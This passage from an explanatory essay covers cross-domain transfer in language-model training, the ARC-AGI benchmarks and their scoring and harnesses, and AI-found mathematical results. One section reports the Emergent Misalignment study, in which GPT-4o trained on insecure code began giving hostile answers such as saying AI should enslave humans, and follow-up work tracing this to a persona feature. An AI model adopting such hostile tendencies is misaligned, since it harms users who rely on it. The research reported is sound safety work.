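| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning improved performance in mathematics by a similar amount. Outside mathematics, imitation improved performance in science and planning but seriously damaged it in programming and following instructions, while reinforcement learning did not damage performance in any of these areas.

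Huan and colleagues summarize such results with a transferability index. They calculate the relative gain on each test, average these gains within a group of tests, and then compute

index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

This index differs from the share in the physics and chemistry example because it compares the gain in B with the gain in A, not with the gain from direct training on B. It is also very sensitive to low starting scores. The model trained by reinforcement learning has an index of about 80 on reasoning tests outside mathematics. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from the planning test, where a starting score of only 10.7 percent makes the relative gain more than 500 percent. Without this test, the index is about 15.

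The planning score jumped by a similar amount under both methods, so much of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer the test expected. But even the smaller figure is above zero, and the programming score rose by 11 points after practice on mathematics alone.

Imitation may do more damage partly because it pushes the model toward another model's way of writing, whatever the effect on its other abilities, whereas reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's own answers more likely than others. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did. Their measurements of its internal values are less convincing. On tests that need little reasoning, these values shifted by 36.9 units after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitation, although the model trained by reinforcement learning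 had improved on those tests and the other had become much worse.

In the experiment by Zouak and colleagues, imitation also did the damage, and reinforcement learning undid it. When Yin and colleagues trained a model to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions, its score on science questions fell from 43.4 to 10.1 percent. Yet Yue and colleagues, in their study of repeated sampling, found that imitating a stronger model was better than reinforcement learning at widening the range of mathematics problems a model could solve. Developers may therefore have to accept damage in some domains to gain new skill in another, unless they mix several domains into the training.

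### Combining skills and finding new strategies

Knowing two skills does not guarantee that a model can use them together. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested this with 40 programs that generate mathematics problems, each designed around a single strategy. They distinguished three ways in which a new problem can go beyond the training problems:

- Exploratory: the new problem is a harder version of a familiar one. A model that has practised counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon must count those in a twelve-sided figure.
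- Compositional: the new problem needs two familiar skills at once. A model that has practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, and separately finding the roots of polynomials, must find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- Transformative: the familiar strategy becomes hopeless, and the model must find another.

An example of the last kind asks how many words of length n one can spell with the letters a, b and c if each is available n − 1 times. In the training problems, the numbers are small enough for the model to check the cases one by one. For general n, it is much easier to count all 3^n words and subtract the three impossible ones, which use only one letter. For words of five letters, that gives 243 − 3 = 240.

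Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models on the simpler problems. The models improved notably on harder versions of familiar problems, only a little on problems that combined skills, and hardly at all on those that needed a new strategy. The training thus improved the use of a known heuristic but rarely produced a different one. Models that failed to switch strategy had to search through more cases as n grew.

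The result concerns small models that practised a few narrow skills, so it does not show that a larger model with broader training would also fail. But it gives a reason to doubt that practising skills separately is enough for a model to learn to combine them. The training may have to include combinations.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training sometimes affects a model's behavior much more broadly than its designers intended. Jan Betley and co-authors reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never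 did.

This experiment has the same design as the others, with insecure code as domain A and conversation as domain B. It also included two controls. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The code itself therefore can't explain the effect. Something the original examples implied about the assistant, such as a willingness to harm the user, apparently spread to conversation.

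The experiment is strong evidence that a model does not keep each domain in a separate compartment. But it transferred a tendency rather than a skill, so it does not show that practice at programming makes a model better at conversation. A later OpenAI study by Miles Wang and co-authors, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found a likely mechanism. The researchers identified an internal pattern that became more active after such training, and linked it to morally questionable characters in the training text. Strengthening the pattern in a normal model produced similar harmful answers, and weakening it in an affected model reduced them.

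This suggests why the effects of narrow training can spread to other domains. If a model already has an internal pattern that affects its behavior in many domains, adjusting that pattern may be easier than learning a rule that applies only to code. Training could adjust a useful pattern in the same way, such as one for checking an answer, but developers can't count on it to do so.

### Shared features and rules of thumb

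Researchers can also look inside a model for mechanisms shared across domains. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and co-authors at the AI company Anthropic broke down the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with separate features for the language of the reply. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the appropriate language.

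A fact that Claude 3.5 Haiku learns in one language can help it in another, because it uses shared features for both. Anthropic reported that the model shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. But translations of a sentence have the same meaning, so sharing features between languages is easier than sharing them between domains such as chess and negotiation.

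Arithmetic looks much less unified. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and co-authors examined how several open language models solve simple arithmetic problems. They found many individual neurons that each applied a crude rule, rather than a single procedure like the one children learn at school. For example, one neuron might respond when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and another when a number has a certain last digit. Each rule makes some answers more likely, and the correct answer usually ends up with the most support. Switching off the neurons behind a rule mainly harmed performance on the problems to which that rule applied.

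This is close to the bundle of heuristics that Ivan Vendrov expected gradient descent to produce. A model that works this way can be accurate on familiar sums without having a method that works for numbers of any length, so it would probably be less accurate outside the range of its training examples.

However, a rule of thumb can be useful in more than one domain. Lindsey and co-authors found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. The second path used a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active in text with no explicit sum, such as a journal reference in which the model had to predict the year from the volume number. To do that, the model in effect adds the volume number to the year the journal began.

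### Larger models

Most of these training experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest systems. Within the range tested, size has not changed the pattern much. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same strengths and weaknesses in transfer at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion, and Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry at 8 billion as at 4 billion. But the larger proportion of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives some reason to expect more transfer in larger models.

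Testing transfer between domains is difficult in the strongest models. Their developers train them on many domains at once and rarely release the versions needed for a proper comparison, such as one trained on everything except law. Their text training also covers almost every subject that people write about. A convincing test therefore needs tasks that the training could not have covered, which usually means inventing new ones.

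## The ARC-AGI tests, built to defeat brute force

In 2019, François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of newly invented tasks, together with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, holds contests on it and has released two successors, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

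### A grid puzzle and a game

In one kind of ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a grid with a few colored shapes floating on a black background, beside a grid with the same shapes resting on the bottom row. Two or three more pairs show the same change with different shapes. The solver then gets a new grid and has to draw the matching grid, cell by cell. The rule is that the shapes fall, as if under gravity. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) mentions other rules, such as completing a pattern or removing everything except the largest structure. The grids have up to 30 cells on a side and ten colors, and a puzzle typically has two to six example pairs.

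Every puzzle has its own rule, so an answer stored from one should not help with another. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, too few for a neural network to learn the rule in the usual way. The rules use only ideas that almost everyone shares, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing history or chemistry gives a solver no advantage.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games. In one of them, ft09, the player can change the color of tiles by clicking on them. Some tiles carry small patterns, and according to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), each pattern shows which neighboring tiles must match a reference color and which must differ from it. But the player gets no instructions and has to work out from the screen what the tiles mean, what a click does and how to finish a level.

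All the games use a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player has up to five keys, an undo key and a click. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

### How brute force got into ARC-AGI-1

A grid of 10 by 10 cells in ten colors can look 10^100 different ways, so guessing the answer to a grid puzzle is hopeless, but guessing the rule is much easier. Each guess can be checked against the example pairs, and a program that turns every example input into the right output has probably captured the rule. If a programmer writes 100 building blocks, such as "rotate the grid" or "keep only the largest object", there are about a million chains of one to three blocks, and a computer can test them all fairly quickly.

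The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the winning entry in the first contest, in 2020, as a brute-force search through programs made from hand-written parts. It solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, and similar searches dominated for the next three years. Larger language models made little difference. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025), developers scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best scores were still around 34 percent.

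In June 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt combined a language model with program search. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and used the puzzle's examples to pick out the ones that worked. This method solved about half of the puzzles in a public set. GPT-4o's programs were much more likely to be right than random chains of operations, but the method still relied on thousands of tries. Later that year, the best contest entries reached 53.5 and 55.5 percent on hidden puzzles. The 53.5 percent entry used test-time training, which trains a network further on a puzzle's own examples before it answers.

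OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5 percent in December 2024, using what Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* calls "extensive computing power". The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) puts the cost at more than $1,000 per puzzle, and at $200 for a cheaper run that scored 75 percent. ARC Prize reported at the time that the cheaper run sampled 6 answers per puzzle and the more expensive one 1,024. By November 2025, heavy sampling was no longer necessary at this level, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75 percent for about 49 cents per puzzle.

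By then the designers had concluded that too much of the test was open to brute force. Chollet and his colleagues later found that the teams in the 2020 contest had together solved 49 percent of the hidden puzzles, always with some form of brute-force program search. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a reply to o3's result, traces the problem to the format. Each puzzle has a single correct solution, and the solver must find the simplest rule that fits the examples. A system can therefore solve many puzzles by trying combinations of known operations, though this alone does not show that o3 worked that way.

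### From 3 to 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids, but its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each new one. A blind search therefore has to try far more combinations. With the same 100 building blocks, there are a million possible chains of three blocks and a trillion of six. People also found the new puzzles harder, taking about 300 seconds on average instead of 30.

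The public version of OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in spring 2025, while people averaged 60 percent, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By December, ARC Prize reported 24 percent for the contest winner at 20 cents per puzzle, 37.6 percent for a commercial model at $2.20, and 54 percent for a system that repeatedly refined a commercial model's answers at $30. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the best contest entries as loops that propose a solution, check it and revise it, so search still played a part.

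In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed 90 percent that month, at a cost per task that Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible.

The Foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the hidden set. The model would then need little search during the test because it had already done the searching in training, as AlphaGo Zero did.

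As evidence, the Foundation cites Gemini 3's reasoning on one puzzle. The prompt represented colors as numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but much weaker evidence of mass practice, since puzzles with this color code had been public since 2019.

### Scoring by the number of moves

For ARC-AGI-3, the designers tried to make blind search fail. They had programs press keys at random and required that no level after the tutorial could be beaten with a million random steps. Tutorials could be easier, and random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

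The scoring also penalizes trial and error. For each level that a player completes, the score compares h, the number of actions in the human baseline, with a, the number the player took. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that learn such games by writing programs, gives the formula for a level as

min(1.15, (h / a)²)

If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 20 gets 25 percent and a player who takes 100 gets 1 percent. Playing better than the baseline earns at most 115 percent.

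The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Unfinished levels count as zero, and a cap keeps very efficient play on early levels from making up for later ones. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three levels but finishes no others scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or about 29 percent. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those three levels scores about 7 percent.

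The score counts only actions taken in the game, so it penalizes brute force there but not in the player's reasoning. A player can consider a million plans before pressing a key without lowering its score, just as trials that an agent runs internally don't lower its score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

To set the baseline, the Foundation had ten members of the public try each candidate game for the first time and kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level was originally the number of actions the second-best player took. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in April 2026 the baseline became the median number of actions among players who completed the level, so that one lucky run would not set the standard.

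The claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum commenter momom2 calls the contrast between people and AI "basically p-hacking", arguing that the designers chose games and a baseline that guaranteed high human scores.

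The selection favors people, but it can't explain how badly AI systems did at first. A model that finished every level with five times as many actions as the baseline would score 4 percent. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

### Games mistaken for Tetris or Breakout

In spring 2026, the Foundation examined 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models usually identified what a single action did but failed to work out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 identified within six steps that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to turn the container the right way and then dip it to copy a target picture.

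The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 speculated that ls20 was like Breakout, with bricks at the top, a paddle and a ball, though the game is about combinations of keys. This is negative transfer, since the model used actions to test another game's rules.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's mistake about how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough to win by accident. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

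The Foundation used AI coding agents for the first pass through the logs and had a person check the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the standard test, so its explanations come from separate runs in which it was prompted to describe its thinking. Those explanations may not exactly match what it did in the standard test.

### What the models were made to forget

In July 2026, OpenAI found that some of this confusion came from the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and left only a record of moves with short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn, with less and less evidence of what it had already tried.

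OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

In the 160 runs, GPT-5.5, at least, may have seemed unable to build on what it had learned only because it lost its reasoning after each move. But that loss does not explain why a model would think of Breakout in the first place.

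Chollet accepted settings of this kind as fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguishes general features open to every customer from harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. The distinction matters because custom harnesses can include a lot of human problem-solving. In an early experiment, researchers at Duke University built a harness with three public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0 to 97.1 percent, but on a different game the model scored 0 with or without it.

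### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

Scores rose quickly over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent on the semi-private games, a hidden set for testing commercial models, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. The Provider Adapter retains the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

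| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter: cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

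Astra scored 96.7 percent at the lowest reasoning-effort setting when its earlier reasoning was available, compared with 62.7 percent at the highest setting when it was not. More reasoning effort usually made a run cheaper, probably because a model that works out a game sooner takes fewer turns. It is unclear why the Standard score was lower at "low" than at "none".

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent. That is still an eightfold increase between two models from the same company. But the 99.9 percent score is arguably more relevant to whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game, because people who took the test could remember their thinking from a minute earlier,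 and nothing in the Provider Adapter is specific to these games.

### A failed prediction about efficiency

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the designers had wrongly predicted that AI would continue to use actions less efficiently than people, and that even an AI system that finished a game would need much more exploration than a person.

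ARC Prize adds that the prediction still holds for brute-force methods, which need far more actions than people do. The strongest models tend either to fail to figure out a game or to figure it out and then play about as efficiently as a person.

Astra's notes show how it did so well. It recorded object positions, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own, a little like algebra. Similar notes might have helped GPT-5.5 with ls20 a few months earlier, but that is a guess.

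A good model of a game also lets an AI search for a solution while taking few actions in the game itself. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For tu93, a maze game with guards, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Its tools for other games included search algorithms. A program like this can try thousands of routes inside its copy of the game and then play only the best one, which earns the same score as seeing that route at a glance.

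Low action counts are therefore good evidence that Astra learned the rules from little experience, which is what Chollet means by intelligence, but they don't measure how much it searched. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as results divided by resources, so under his definition the computation would also count.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent on 17 November. ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness, so these scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7 percent.

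Smaller models in the same list did well on the grid puzzles and very badly on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0, 61.3 and 2.82 percent on the same three tests. The games may need exploration and memory that the puzzles don't, or these models may have been trained on puzzles like those in the first two tests. Either way, their skill at inferring rules from grids helped them little in games that also depend on it.

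### What a game costs

The Foundation's report and *Schema* both give the size of the semi-private set as 55 games. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, and its 62.7 percent run cost about $475 per game. GPT-5.5's 0.43 percent run had cost around $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, or about $180 per game.

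ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished. Excluding the bonus, Astra's best run cost about 27 times as much as a human tester.

But that figure is per attempt, and many human attempts failed. If two out of ten people finish a game, the ten attempts and two bonuses cost about $138, or $69 per success. If six finish it, each success costs about $26. At those success rates, Astra cost between 5 and 13 times as much per solved game as people did.

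ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to power a human brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. People look hundreds of thousands of times cheaper by this measure, partly because it compares only the energy cost of a brain with the full commercial price of a model.

### Cheap specialists

Some very small systems do surprisingly well on the grid puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, which has no neural network. It uses an evolutionary search that alters and recombines candidate programs to find a short one that explains the examples with few errors. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search.

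AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The 2025 contest winner, which solved 24 percent of a hidden set, cost over 5,000 times as much per puzzle. Together, the two systems reached 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, so search with good heuristics evidently solves some puzzles that a trained network misses.

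Cognizant, an information technology company, trained a transformer with only 75 million parameters entirely on ARC data. The training data included recolored, rotated and reflected copies of the puzzles, and the example pairs from the test puzzles but not their answers. The system generates several candidate grids, discards those that break a pattern common to all the examples, and ranks the rest. It solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles within two guesses. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip.

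On ARC-AGI-2, the same approach solved about 17 percent of the tasks. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small transformer, trained in an hour and a half, that scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is clearly harder for specialist systems, as its designers intended.

These systems can't chat, write software or play chess. A system can therefore score 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 without general ability, which makes o3's 87.5 percent weaker evidence of such ability. The designers supplied much of the knowledge about grids that a general solver would have to work out for itself.

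Built-in knowledge was less useful in the games. The team that won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, in June 2026, used an open 27-billion-parameter model that writes and runs code as it plays. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that it did better when left to improvise.

### Practice, and worlds that can be simulated

Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model whose developers could have known the ARC-AGI-3 format during training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that they trained it on similar games. Anthropic has not explained the model's gain on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize attributes to better logical reasoning.

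The best outside evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having trained on games of this genre, though Ning's test can't show what was in the training data.

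The Foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. But this rule still allows a lot of overlap. If two games have 1,000-line solutions that share 800 lines, one program for both needs 1,200 lines. That is only 40 percent shorter than 2,000, so the rule would allow both games. A developer who trained a model on many invented games might well cover much of what the hidden games share.

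The scores would still be meaningful after such training. A model that has practised a thousand games and then learns a new one in fewer moves than a person has transferred some of what it learned. People who took the test had also played games before. ARC-AGI-3 can't show how far the skill extends beyond small puzzle games.

The games are also unusually easy to simulate. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single observation can establish a rule. Nothing moves until the player acts, and it is always clear what counts as winning a level. A player who has learned the rules can plan a whole level before making a move. In a negotiation or a biology laboratory, the same action may have different results each time, and it may be unclear what counts as winning. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness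 of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

The Foundation is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Case and Danger also expect ARC-AGI-4 to concern open-ended innovation, though they wrote before any official material on it had appeared. Such a test would need a new kind of verifier, because nobody can write down in advance the correct answer to a task that asks for something new.

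## Mathematical discoveries by AI and how they were reached

Unsolved mathematical problems already come close to an open-ended test, because nobody knows the answer in advance but a person or a program can check a proposed one. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, people used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November 2026.

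To tell whether search or transfer produced a correct answer, a reader needs more than the answer itself. It helps to know how many attempts the solver made, what they cost, who or what checked the answer, whether the key tool came from another field, and whether people could use the method again.

### Improving programs by mutation

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, looked for mathematical objects by searching for short programs that build them. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as color and shape, and each feature has three variants. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such trio. The full deck has 81 cards, and its largest cap set has 20.

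FunSearch worked on an imaginary deck with eight features, which has 3^8 = 6,561 cards. A fixed program went through the cards in order of priority and kept each one that did not complete a set with two cards it had already kept. FunSearch had to find a good function for assigning the priorities, and it did so in a loop:

1. It took some high-scoring functions from its store and put them into a prompt.
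2. A language model wrote a new function in the same vein, which served as the mutation.
3. An ordinary program ran the new function, counted the cards in the resulting cap set and stored the function with its score.

With about a million samples from the language model, this loop found a cap set of 512 cards, while the largest previously known had 496. For any two cards, exactly one other card completes a set, so to verify the result, a computer only has to check for each of the 130,816 pairs that the completing card is not in the collection.

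The search took a million samples, which is a lot of trial and error, but it was far from blind, since a deck of 6,561 cards has about 10^1,975 possible collections, too many to search at random. The language model could write working code, and short programs tend to produce regular patterns. The model did not use a theorem from another field. On a related problem, DeepMind's researchers read one of the programs, noticed an unexpected symmetry, and got a better result by searching only for objects with that symmetry.

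AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, edits whole programs and uses stronger language models. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch needed up to millions. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method that works for all such matrices, which dates from 1969.

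The mathematician Terence Tao and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) describes a loop that keeps the best 10 percent of the programs and repeats tens of thousands of times. The system matched the best known solution on most of the problems and improved on it for some. Tao drew on two of its findings for follow-up papers.

These systems depend on a score for partial success. A cap set of 500 cards is better than one of 480, so the search can improve step by step. A partial proof has no such score, so a search for proofs usually needs more knowledge to guide it.

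DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on about 80 million statements. When given a hard problem, it generates millions of similar ones and trains on those first. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate DeepMind system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth.

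Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof was slow because it had to prove any theorem missing from Lean's library from scratch. DeepMind's general model Gemini Deep Think, which solved five of the six problems in 2025, needed less search because it could cite known theorems, as mathematicians do.

### When the answer was already in the library

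In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers rather than producing its own. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, marks one as open if he doesn't know of a solution, so GPT-5's literature search was useful for finding papers he had missed.

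The next month, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had taken six hours to prove Erdős problem 124, which had been open for about 30 years. The proof was new and a program had checked it, but the problem was easier than it looked. In two of the three papers where Erdős discussed it, he left out an assumption, and without it the statement follows from a known result. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) quotes Tao as saying that people were already scanning the rest of the list for misstated problems and others that could be solved quickly. The age of an open problem is therefore weak evidence of its difficulty, since perhaps nobody has looked at it closely.

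A case from December 2025 looks more like transfer. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the model used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones.

### Primitive sets and a formula about primes

In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved a statement about primitive sets using a formula that was well known in a neighboring part of number theory. A primitive set is a set of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no member divides another. For example, 6, 10 and 15 form a primitive set, but 2 and 6 do not. Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. The proof shows that this total can't stay clearly above 1 when all the members are very large, which answers a question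 he and two colleagues had asked.

The formula splits the logarithm of a number among its divisors:

log n = sum of Λ(d) over all divisors d of n

Λ(d) is log p if d is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For 12, the divisors 2 and 4 each contribute log 2, and the divisor 3 contributes log 3, so the sum is log 12.

Dividing both sides by log n turns the shares into probabilities. Starting at 12 and dividing by a divisor chosen with these probabilities gives 6 with a 28 percent chance, 3 with a 28 percent chance, and 4 with a 44 percent chance. Repeating the step produces a chain such as 12, 4, 2, 1, in which every number divides all the earlier ones. A chain can therefore contain at most one member of a primitive set.

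If the chain starts at a suitably chosen huge number, it passes through a given large number a with probability about 1/(a log a). The chain can hit at most one member of the set, so the probabilities for all the members add up to at most about 1, which is the bound Erdős asked about.

A mathematician can learn this argument and try it on other questions about divisors. It came from a session with a commercial chatbot, so the successful attempt cost little. But people had given chatbots many other Erdős problems without getting a proof, and the price of one session doesn't include the cost of those failed attempts.

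### Points at distance one

In 1946, Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find the maximum number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because most points have four neighbors at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until a longer distance became the unit. On an ordinary grid, a point has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Larger grids contain distances with more such neighbors, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, n points form fewer than n^(1 + δ) pairs at unit distance once n is large enough.

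In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample from one of its models. For some fixed δ, it gives arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with more than n^(1 + δ) pairs.

The idea starts from Erdős's grid, treating the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Here 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and many other primes also split into two factors. Multiplying one factor from each of these primes gives a point whose distance from the center is the same whichever factors are chosen. Different choices give different points, so using more of these primes gives more neighbors.

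The model replaced this system with much larger ones from algebraic number theory, the study of numbers that solve polynomial equations. These larger systems offer far more ways to combine factors. The construction projects a finite piece of such a system onto the plane so that a great many pairs of points are exactly 1 apart.

Here the key tool came from outside combinatorial geometry, the problem's field, although Erdős's own grid had already used a little number theory. The model's method could also be reused. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that only a week later, human researchers adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture.

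### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

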